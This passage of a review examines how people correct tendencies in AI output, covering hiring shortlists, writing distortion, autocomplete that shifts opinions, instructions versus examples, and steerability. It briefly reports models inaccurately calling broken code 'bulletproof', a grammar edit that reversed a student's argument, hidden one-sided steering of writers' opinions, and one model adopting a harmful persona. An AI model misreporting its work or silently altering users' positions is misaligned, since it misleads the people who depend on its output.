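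Neither standard is clearly right. The ratio compares women and men in the whole database, so it would fall below 1 even without bias if most vacancies were in trades with few qualified women. However, when Kaya and Bogers looked at each job category separately, men were still overrepresented in 74 of the 87. The recruiters' own searches may be biased too. The AI learned from candidates' responses to recruiters' earlier choices, and recruiters made some of those choices when they could see names and photos.

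The recruiters probably weren't correcting for gender on purpose, because by the time of the study the system hid candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have wanted a diverse shortlist, consciously or not, but the recruiters may just have disagreed with the AI about who was suitable. For vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio rose with each step that required more attention, from 0.73 among the candidates they saw to 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted.

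The highest ratio, 0.88, came from searches that recruiters made after looking at the AI's list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce fairer results than either alone. That may be true, but recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others from the start. An experiment that provided the list at random would settle the question.

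People may be less able to resist the model in other hiring decisions. Kaya and Bogers cite work by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) as evidence that biased recommendations from language models can alter and limit people's decisions. At Jobindex, a recruiter who doubted the list could search the whole database and find the women it had missed. A recruiter who receives only ten names from a model can reject some of them, but has to go back to all the applications to find anyone better.

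## Correcting text that a model has written or suggested

A tendency is harder to spot in a letter than in a shortlist, which a recruiter can check name by name. The job applicant from the first section can see that "I led the project" is wrong because she knows what she did, but most of a model's changes aren't factual errors. Nobody can say exactly how confident a cover letter should sound, and a model can make someone sound confident through a dozen small changes that each look harmless.

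Suppose a model strengthens 12 phrases in a job applicant's letter, making one of them false. She fixes that one and keeps the other 11 because they read well. The letter is now accurate, but if all 12 phrases contribute equally to how confident she seems, she has removed only a twelfth of the added confidence, a correction share of about 0.08. She may also find the remaining effect hard to notice because she already knows how confident she is, while the employer can judge only from the letter.

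### What readers infer about the writer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines what readers notice. In the study, 2,939 people in the UK wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, and 8,798 more took part in tests of trust and persuasion.

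In the main study, for each of three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, 1,501 writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and readers rated both versions on 29 attributes.

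| Readers' impression (0–100 scale) | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

These figures leave out the 15.7% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own paragraph, because these writers would probably not have used the AI version. Elsewhere the paper gives the increase in extremity as 4.3 points, a trivial difference.

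Readers also thought that people who used AI were better educated and had higher incomes. The odds that a reader thought the writer was a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high with AI. For example, if half of readers thought so from someone's own paragraph, about 80% would think so from the AI version.

The three models, all from 2025 or earlier, each changed impressions by an average of 8.6 to 8.8 points across 20 scales. The size of the change depended more on what the writer supplied than on the model. It averaged 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

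Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions. They compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate. The comparison was needed because a change in how someone comes across isn't always an error. A person who writes awkwardly may seem less knowledgeable than she is, and a model could correct that impression.

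AI made writers who had seemed unusually unsure of themselves (at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence) seem 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for those at the 90th percentile. Some of this gap is probably regression to the mean, since a paragraph can get a very low score partly by chance.

### Editing until the text reflects one's opinion

The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and usually only slightly. The median similarity between the paragraphs before and after editing was 0.96 (1 means identical), or roughly five changed words in a paragraph of 125. The shifts in readers' impressions were much the same whether or not the analysis included the edits, so editing must have corrected almost none of the shifts.

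Many writers probably saw nothing to correct. They clearly preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Convenience is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

The same writers rated how acceptable they would find various effects of AI, from 0 to 100. They were happy to seem clearer (80.8) and more informative (72.5), but they generally disliked AI changing their apparent opinions, emotions or background. Seeming more politically extreme scored only 35.0. The effects that writers found most acceptable tended to be the largest, so AI mostly had the effects they wanted, along with some they didn't. These ratings are averages, so some writers whose paragraphs became more extreme may not have minded.

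The stakes were also low. Someone about to send a paragraph to her employer or publish it under her name might well edit it more.

### Telling writers what AI does to their text

Writers who object to an effect but keep the text may not know about the effect, or they may accept it in exchange for clearer writing. To distinguish between these explanations, Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a notice before they edited and again before they chose between the paragraphs. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both.

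None of the notices had a detectable effect. Writers who saw no notice edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and clearly preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. With only about 160 writers per group, the study could easily have missed a change of five percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people prefer AI text. That conclusion may be too strong, because a writer who has read the notice knows that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but still doesn't know whether it has done so in her paragraph, which phrases are responsible or how much they have changed the impression.

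### Reducing the distortion at its source

In a further study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the researchers tried to change the models' output instead. The models worked only from the writers' lists of reasons and, with no intervention, made the writers' opinions seem 7.4 points more extreme. When the researchers added an instruction that described the problem and told the models to preserve the writer's position, the increase was 6.2 points. The difference between the two results could be due to chance.

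*Reranking*, which means producing several paragraphs and picking the best by some measure, worked better. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two *reward models*, programs that predict how people would score a text. One predicted where readers would place the writer's own paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposal) to 100 (strongly for it), judging only by her list of reasons. The other predicted where they would place each AI paragraph. The system then chose the AI paragraph with the lowest penalty:

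**penalty = w × |extremity of the AI paragraph − extremity of the writer's own paragraph|**

Extremity is the distance from 50, the midpoint. The weight *w* is 0.688 if the AI paragraph is more extreme than the writer's and 0.448 if it is more moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.

Suppose readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, which is an extremity of 20. An AI paragraph at 76 has an extremity of 26 and a penalty of 0.688 × 6, or about 4.1. One at 62 has an extremity of 12 and a penalty of 0.448 × 8, or about 3.6. The system picks the paragraph at 62, although it is further from the writer's position. The formula doesn't account for which side a paragraph takes, so one at 30, which also has an extremity of 20, would have no penalty. This does no harm as long as the model argues for the writer's side.

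Reranking cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a correction share of about 0.54. But the share of cases in which writers clearly preferred the AI paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Reranking also weakened effects that writers liked, reducing the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each.

Röttger and colleagues think these effects are hard to separate because readers who find a paragraph more extreme also tend to find its author clearer and more confident. They warn that developers will have little incentive to offer a less distorting assistant if users like it less. However, the system selected paragraphs only for their political position, and one that also selected for clarity might lose fewer users.

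### Whether the changed impressions matter

The last two studies tested whether readers act on such impressions. In one, 802 readers repeatedly received 20p and chose how much to give the author of a paragraph, believing that the author would receive triple that amount and could return some of it. They gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points more than the unassisted ones on a 100-point scale.

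Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most (2.49p and 2.87 points). Where it had changed them least, AI-assisted authors received 0.58p more, and their paragraphs were not detectably more persuasive than the human ones.

Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself produces the extra trust and persuasion. But they selected paragraphs by how much AI had changed them, and AI tended to change paragraphs most when the writer's own version was weak. Readers may trust the author of a good paragraph more than the author of a poor one. The extra trust and persuasion could also come from changes writers welcomed, such as greater clarity, rather than from those they objected to.

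### Asking only for grammar

A cautious writer might draft the text herself and ask a model only to fix the grammar. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could compare human revisions with AI ones. They gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar only.

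One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the reason to say that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence contradicts itself because it gives the cars' benefits as a reason for not being ready. A careful student would probably notice this, but one checking only the spelling and commas might not.

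Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such changes but do not count them, so it is unclear how common they are. They measured how much each essay changed overall, using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The students' own revisions changed these numbers slightly and in many different directions. The models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

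Such programs respond to style as well as meaning, so a large movement doesn't prove that an argument changed. Some of the experts' comments concerned content, and a model might have acted on those despite the instruction. However, the researchers report that including the comments made the revised essays less uniform.

The models also made the essays less personal. Even when told to make minimal edits, they used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. The loss of a few instances of "I" is easy to overlook in an essay that otherwise reads well, but the word helps show that a particular person is speaking.

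### More extreme or more neutral

In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 let it generate much of the text.

The proportion of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the 45 people without access. This is a relative increase, for example from 30% to about 51%.

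The result is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests, because the heavy users chose to rely on the model. People without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use. The groups were also small, and another language model, GPT-4o, classified which side each essay took.

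People who used the model heavily described their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access to it described theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. The heavy users had noticed these shortcomings and still left them in the text.

This experiment appears to contradict the British study by Röttger and colleagues, in which AI made people seem more extreme. The results may differ because the models received different input. In the British study, the model had the writer's position and argued for it. In the essay experiment, people could give it an open question, and a chatbot may well respond to one by setting out both sides. If so, a writer can't rely on a simple rule such as toning everything down, because whether the model makes her text more or less extreme depends on how she uses it.

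This sort of shift can still happen when people have a professional stake in what they write. Scientists who review papers for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, are not allowed to generate their reviews with AI, and senior colleagues can see their names. A detection program nevertheless classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 of these with the same number of human reviews of the same papers.

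Human reviewers were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness, while AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. If every sentence in an AI-generated review were accurate, a reviewer who checked it sentence by sentence would find nothing to correct, even though the review might weigh the paper's merits differently than a human would.

### Suggestions that arrive while people are still thinking

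*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an assistant that suggests text while people write could change their opinions as well as their text. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, and hidden instructions steered it towards one side of the argument.

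People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good for society, according to 500 independent judges. The assistant that criticised social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Attitudes shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction (0.22 and 0.19). The researchers did not measure opinions beforehand, but random assignment should have made the groups similar.

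Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions. The suggestions' influence was strongest among those who finished in under 160 seconds. It was about half as large, but still clear, among those who took four to six minutes. Slower writers may have been more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that slowing down would protect everyone.

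Few people noticed the slant. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed that they were, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite view. Even in the second group, more than half said the suggestions were balanced. About 34% of participants who shared the assistant's opinion thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 20% of those who didn't share it.

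To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a similar assistant, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging a suggestion before they had fully worked out their own ideas, and then developed the idea it contained. Topics the assistant had suggested were more likely to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for the words people had accepted directly.

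The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. But editing only lets a person remove an idea she recognises as unwanted. She can't learn from it what she would have written if the suggestion had appeared ten seconds later.

The assistants in these experiments were deliberately one-sided, and most slants in everyday assistants are probably weaker. Later experiments have added warnings to assistants of this kind. People also resist some suggestions without help. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people wrote short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. Writers overrode suggestions that went against gender stereotypes, such as making a president a woman, much more often than suggestions that matched them. Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, anti-stereotypical stories did not outnumber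 stereotypical ones in any scenario.

This fits the difference between the 10% and the 30% in the earlier experiment. People question suggestions that conflict with what they expect, so they are likely to leave a tendency uncorrected when it matches their assumptions, even if they would reject it on reflection.

### What people change when they edit

People edit more when they care how a text sounds. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose kinds of writing in which their personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They spent at least two minutes editing each AI draft to sound like themselves, and also wrote other pieces unaided.

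Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, for instance by replacing "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". They also removed dashes, changed "assistance" to "help", cut flowery phrases and added religious language to eulogies. The researchers used a program to score how similar texts were in style. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the person's own writing, but the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style. They were also more like other participants' edited texts than like the same person's unaided writing.

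Yet participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the pieces they had written alone. They may have missed the remaining traces of the model, or the program may have counted features that they don't consider part of their style. Baumler and colleagues may also have underestimated how well participants did, because they had only two unaided texts per person for comparison, on different topics from the edited ones.

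People may also edit text less when it reads fluently. In an experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), researchers with relevant expertise prepared abstracts of scientific papers for an imaginary conference. When they didn't know where the abstracts came from, they made fewer edits to AI-generated ones than to human-written ones, partly because they found the AI text easier to read.

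People most readily correct what they can compare with something they know, such as the app they used for a call or a word they would never say. A writer can check stance and emphasis in the same way if she lists her main points, and how sure she is of each, before she sees the model's version. She can then look for reasons the model has added or dropped, and for any "perhaps" it has removed.

A list won't help her correct the impression the letter gives of her, because no single phrase makes her seem richer, better educated or more likely to be a native speaker. A friend could tell her how the letter comes across, but readers judge the same text so differently that one person's reaction is unlikely to reveal a shift of four or five points. Röttger and colleagues could detect that shift only by averaging over thousands of readers.

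## Correcting the model through instructions and controls

The job applicant could save herself some editing by asking the model not to strengthen or weaken any of her claims. If the model still changes "I helped to run the project" to "I led the project", either she didn't convey what she wanted, for example because she asked only for a letter that sounded like her, or she asked clearly and the model didn't follow the instruction. Clearer wording would solve the first problem but might not solve the second.

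### Describing what one wants

People can find it hard to put their preferences into words even when their choices follow a pattern. To measure this, Ellis and Huang (*Should I State or Should I Show?*, April 2026 version) had 147 adults in the United States make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Later they made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with the agent's. Part of the participants' pay could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write carefully.

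The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. They differed only in what they knew about the person.

| What the agent received | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 75% |
| Both | 72% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the past choices | 74% |

Guessing would match 50%. Past choices guided the agent better than instructions did, but only by four percentage points, or about half a question in 13. Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, and the new lotteries differed from the old ones, so it is unclear how high a perfect agent would have scored. A standard economic model fitted to each person's past choices reached 76%, which suggests that the agent was already learning most of what it could from those choices.

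The gap was largest for people whose choices are hard to sum up in a rule. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. Standard theory implies she should still choose the $30 gamble, but many people switch, and someone who doesn't realise that she switches can't mention it in her instructions. Six of the 13 questions in each set tested for such reversals. For the 24% of people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. For those who showed three or four, the agent with written instructions did about 10% worse than the one with past choices.

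Two further tests suggest that the instructions were a bigger problem than Claude's reading of them. In the first, the agent used each person's instructions to predict choices that the person had already made and could see while writing. It got only 69% right. In the second, Claude wrote its own description from the same past choices and writing directions that participants had received. An agent that followed Claude's description did significantly better than one that followed the person's instructions, so written instructions could have conveyed more than the participants' did.

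The result depends on which model writes the description, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its descriptions were no better than those people wrote themselves, but GPT-5.4 did benefit from Claude's descriptions. The participants also had little practice and were required to spend only a minute on the task, so someone who revises her standing instructions over several months might do better.

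*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023), which Ellis and Huang cite, found that prompts were hard to write for a much earlier generation of models. Ellis and Huang found that the difficulty remains with a model that follows instructions fairly well.

### Choosing between instructions and examples

Participants also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Of the 147, 59% chose the agent that had their past choices. About 35% chose the agent that turned out to match them less well. With only 13 questions, one lucky match changes an agent's score by almost eight percentage points, so some of these people chose sensibly but were unlucky.

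Participants' expectations are stronger evidence that they made a mistake. Those who chose the agent with written instructions thought it would do 7.3 points better than the other agent, but on average it did 4.1 points worse. People often misjudge what an AI will choose, and here they also misjudged how well they had instructed it. When they explained their decision, 77% mentioned the AI's ability and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate.

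When Claude was the agent, giving it both written instructions and past choices produced worse results than giving it past choices alone. The two single-source agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions. In those cases, the agent with both sources followed the written instructions 66% of the time, although past choices were the more accurate guide. GPT-5.4 followed past choices more often (48% of the time, against 34% for Claude), and having both sources did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

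For correcting a tendency, however, Claude's habit may be better. Ellis and Huang count a prediction as right if it matches what the person went on to choose, which is reasonable for lotteries. But past choices don't show which habits a person wants to drop. Suppose the recruiter has favoured famous universities for years and now asks a model not to. Her past shortlists reflect the preference she wants to remove, and an agent that gave them more weight than her instructions would bring it back.

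### Trying again

In everyday use, people usually find out that an instruction has failed when they see the answer. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities to keep diaries in the two weeks before a workshop. Participants noted occasions when a language model's answer didn't fit, what they did about it and how it ended.

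Most of the users tried to correct the model by writing further instructions. One asked for a shorter answer without "redundant pretentious words". Another gave the model articles and authors' names, and told it to forget certain terms. A third repeated the request more directly, with "a bit of angry wording".

When a series of scenarios began to contradict one another, one participant asked for a new scenario in a separate chat and thought this helped. When the model kept failing to fix some code, the same participant asked for a workaround. Others gave up or never tried to correct the model. One had no interest in learning prompt-writing tricks, and another spent longer asking for a figure than it would have taken to draw it.

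The diaries show both points of failure. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material, but admitted that the request had been very broad. Naming some countries might have been enough. Another participant asked the model to fix some code and got solutions that the model called "bulletproof" but that didn't work. That request was clear enough, and it is hard to see how rewording it would have helped.

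A repair of this kind usually fixes one answer and leaves the tendency in place. If a model leans towards American sources, a historian who corrects it may have to correct it again later, unless she puts the correction in her standing instructions. Arzberger and colleagues describe the repairs but don't count how often each kind worked. They found their participants through personal academic networks, so the diaries aren't evidence of what most people do. Still, participants with more technical experience were more willing to keep trying, which suggests that people who know the least about these systems may also be the least able to correct them through instructions.

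### When the model does something else as well

A model can also carry out a request but change something the user wanted to keep. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It scores each text on a few properties, so that every text is a point in a space. The original text, the goal and the model's output are then three points, and the *steering error* is the distance from the output to the goal.

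That distance has two parts. One lies along the line from the original to the goal, and shows whether the model went too far or not far enough. The other lies at right angles to that line, and shows how far the text drifted to the side. Chang and colleagues call the two measures miscalibration and orthogonality. When the model doesn't go far enough, they can be written as

**shortfall = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change**

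**side effects = error at right angles to it / size of the actual change**

Suppose a user asks a model to make a letter 3 units more formal without changing its length. The new letter is 2 units more formal and 1 unit longer. In (formality, length) coordinates, the original is at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 0) and the new letter is at (2, 1).

- The steering error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.
- The shortfall is 1 / 3, or about 0.33, because the letter is one unit less formal than requested.
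- The letter moved √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 units in all, and ended 1 unit off to the side. The side-effect score is therefore 1 / 2.24, or about 0.45.

If the user wanted to restore 3 units of formality that the model had removed earlier, the correction share for formality is 2/3. That share seems good, but it doesn't include the extra length. The side-effect score can also be misleading, because a model can keep it low by returning the text almost unchanged, so each number is of little use without the other.

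The researchers applied these measures to 2,048 requests to rewrite passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot summaries. Each request asked for changes to three of four properties (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), in words such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and left the fourth alone. The researchers measured all four properties with fixed formulas and rescaled the results to make them comparable.

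Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were hardly smaller. The median shortfall or overshoot was 0.667 for the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the large one. The best median side-effect score on a single attempt was 0.718, from Llama 3.3. At that level, a text changes about as much in ways that weren't requested as in the way that was.

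Some of that sideways movement may come from incomplete responses rather than unwanted changes. If a user asks for equal increases in formality and difficulty and gets only the increase in formality, the formula gives a side-effect score of 0.71, even though the model hasn't changed anything the user wanted to keep. Every request in the main test involved three properties, so uneven responses like this probably account for part of the 0.718.

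In a simpler test, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to make texts harder to read and didn't mention formality. As a side effect, it tended to make them more formal too. It also did worse on requests that went against this association, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. The steering error was 0.535 for these requests, against 0.404 when both properties were meant to move in the same direction. The two often go together in real writing, but the formulas don't require it. A lawyer who wants a contract explained in simple but formal language might run into this problem.

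More detailed instructions fixed only part of the problem. The small Llama model's shortfall or overshoot fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the researchers added specific directions and left out a sentence telling the model to change nothing else. A worried user would naturally write that sentence, but it may have made the model change too little. Severe side effects remained with every wording the researchers tried.

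Asking for several drafts worked better. When a program picked the best of four drafts by the small model, the median steering error was 0.404, lower than for a single attempt by any of the larger models. But each further doubling of the number of drafts reduced the error by 0.031 at most. Someone also has to work out which draft is closest to the goal, which would be much harder for a user comparing four letters by eye than for a program using formulas.

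Retraining the small model on a simpler task with two properties cut its average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side-effect score stayed about the same (0.147 before and 0.160 after). This is partly because the original model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Ordinary users can't retrain a model. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may well follow such requests with fewer side effects.

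### Instructions that wear off

A model can adopt the style a user asks for and then gradually lose it. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) gave three models system prompts that set a style for conversations of 100 turns. The "cold" prompt asked for helpful but distant and unemotional replies, and the "sarcastic" one asked for good advice in a mocking tone. To see how far each style was from the model's default, they replayed the same user messages with no style prompt and had a language model score all the replies on seven-point scales.

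| Model | Cold, early | Cold, late | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |

The cold style lost between 15% and 28% of its distance from the default, so most of the effect remained. Sarcasm lost about 60% in two of the models but hardly faded in Gemini, which had also moved furthest initially. The same instruction can therefore have a stronger and more lasting effect on one model than on another, so users who switch models can't assume their old instructions will work as before. The models differed even more in a separate test with a deliberately harmful persona, which GPT-4o mini rejected in all 100 attempts and Gemini adopted in all 100.

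The cold style faded about twice as much in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. Reani and colleagues point out that people may have good reasons to want emotional distance on these subjects. They argue that developers are entitled to block harmful personas, but that a user who asks for a neutral tone should be able to keep it.

It is uncertain how much of the fading would occur with real users. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models tested, also wrote the users' messages in advance and scored the replies. Its empathy scores agreed closely with human ratings, but its scores for human-likeness, the other half of the "cold" measure, agreed only moderately. For each reply, it was also given human-rated examples from the same style and stage of conversation, so its scores may partly reproduce patterns in those examples.

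A style may also have faded simply because the program kept only the more recent part of each long conversation, which could have cut out the instructions. Gemini's lasting sarcasm counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model could have been imitating its own recent replies. A user who notices a style wearing off could repeat the instruction or start a new chat, though the experiment tested neither.

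### Changing a model's character to reduce its bias

Some instructions target a tendency only indirectly. For instance, a developer might hope that giving a model an honest and agreeable persona would also make it treat social groups more equally. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested this by instructing three models to act as people with high or low levels of six personality traits.

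In one test, the models continued sentences about people from different groups, and a program rated how positive the text was, from −1 to 1. Feng and colleagues then calculated the average difference between pairs of groups. If three groups score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the average difference is 0.2. A cheerful persona that adds 0.2 to every score would make the text more positive about every group but leave the average difference unchanged. A reader who saw only a few of the new sentences might well think the model had become fairer.

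In the experiment, the personas changed the overall tone considerably, but in most of the 144 combinations of model, persona and subject area, the gap between groups did not change detectably. The few exceptions were mainly in GPT-4o mini, where a highly agreeable persona narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11 and a highly emotional one widened the gap between religious groups by 0.10.

These shifts are exceptions, although the paper's subtitle claims that persona instructions redistribute bias. With 144 comparisons, about seven would look reliable by chance alone at the usual 95% standard. It is safer to conclude that the personas mostly left the gaps unchanged. That is still a problem for anyone hoping to use personas to reduce bias, and the shifts in GPT-4o mini are a reason to also check how a model writes about religion after an instruction seems to have improved how it writes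 about race.

A second test used questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, so that the right answer was always "unknown". The bias score was

**bias = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of errors that fit a stereotype − 1)**

A model that gets half of the questions wrong, with 80% of its errors fitting a stereotype, scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 30. Without a persona, GPT-4o mini scored 0 on gender and race but 70 on physical appearance. No persona systematically reduced these scores in any model, and some raised them. A third test asked the models to associate words with groups. Their stereotyped associations were already close to the maximum, so they could have fallen considerably, but the personas rarely changed them.

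None of these personas included a request to be fair, so the results don't show that direct instructions are useless. The evidence on such instructions is mixed. Feng and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that prompts meant to remove bias often succeed only superficially. But *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites Bowen and colleagues (2025), who found that models showed strong racial biases in mortgage decisions and that these biases became smaller when the prompt required unbiased decisions.

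### Asking a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues studied a different set of tendencies, the mistakes and inconsistencies that psychologists have found in people's economic decisions. One of the decision problems they used comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first version, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a certain $500. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Both versions offer the same choice between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second.

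The researchers gave problems like this to 12 models from four families, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Larger and newer models were more likely to share human inconsistencies when the problem concerned preferences, as this one does. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, and the older Claude 2 to only one. On questions about probabilities and forecasts, larger and newer models were less likely to share human inconsistencies. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two correctly. A user of the larger models would therefore have had more to correct when asking which gamble to take than when asking for a probability.

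A short instruction to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, produced a modest improvement on both kinds of question. Longer instructions that combined this role with further information that should have been useful did not reduce the biases. This contrasts with the rewriting experiment by Chang and colleagues, where more specific directions did bring the model closer to the requested amount of change. The models in the economics study are all several generations old, so its detailed results will probably become outdated sooner than its general lesson. Adding sensible content to an instruction doesn't reliably make it work better, so a user has to test the longer version too.

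Some departures from the theory may also not need correcting. An error about probability is an error whatever the user prefers. But a cautious saver who prefers a guaranteed $500 may want an adviser that respects her caution, and instructing the model to be rational could remove a tendency she would rather keep.

### Sliders, forms and switches

If words are a clumsy way to control a model, other controls might work better. In the workshops that followed the diaries, Arzberger and colleagues asked participants to design some. One drew a world map that would show where an answer's material came from, with a compass for shifting its focus to another region. Others wanted sliders for trading one value off against another, or filters for language and date of publication. These were sketches, and nobody tested them. Many would show the user a tendency and let her adjust it in the same place, two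 functions that chatbots usually lack.

A slider would help most with the first point of failure. Someone who would never think to mention regional focus might notice that an answer is too American if she saw a control for regional focus. She also wouldn't have to find the right words, but she could adjust only the properties the designer had thought to include.

It would help less with the second point of failure. The requests in Chang and colleagues' experiment already resembled a form with adjustable parts, because a program filled in the property, the direction and a word for the amount. The models still produced side effects, and a slider that generates the same sentence would presumably lead to them too. A better design might show all the properties after every change, so that a user who turns up the formality can see that the length has also increased.

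Some controls don't use language at all. In *From Attribution to Action*, every participant corrected a vision model by adjusting its internal components. This is the most successful correction by users in any of these studies, but it is hard to know how much of the success was due to the controls.

One reason is that when everyone succeeds, the study can't show whether some people are better at this than others, or how difficult a fault has to be before people start to fail. The tasks may have been easy. A perfect result in a small group also doesn't rule out a fair number of failures in a larger one. If ten people all succeed, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

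The faults were also easy to see, and trial and error works well when a person can tell immediately that she has fixed something. If the recruiter had similar switches for her model, she would have to rerun her paired applications after every adjustment to check whether it had worked.

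## What warnings and labels change

A warning is much easier to introduce than a new set of controls. A developer can add one in an afternoon, a user can read it in seconds, and legislators can require it, as some have proposed for chatbots that minors use. In some experiments, a warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence, but in others it made almost no difference.

### Labels that only identify the AI

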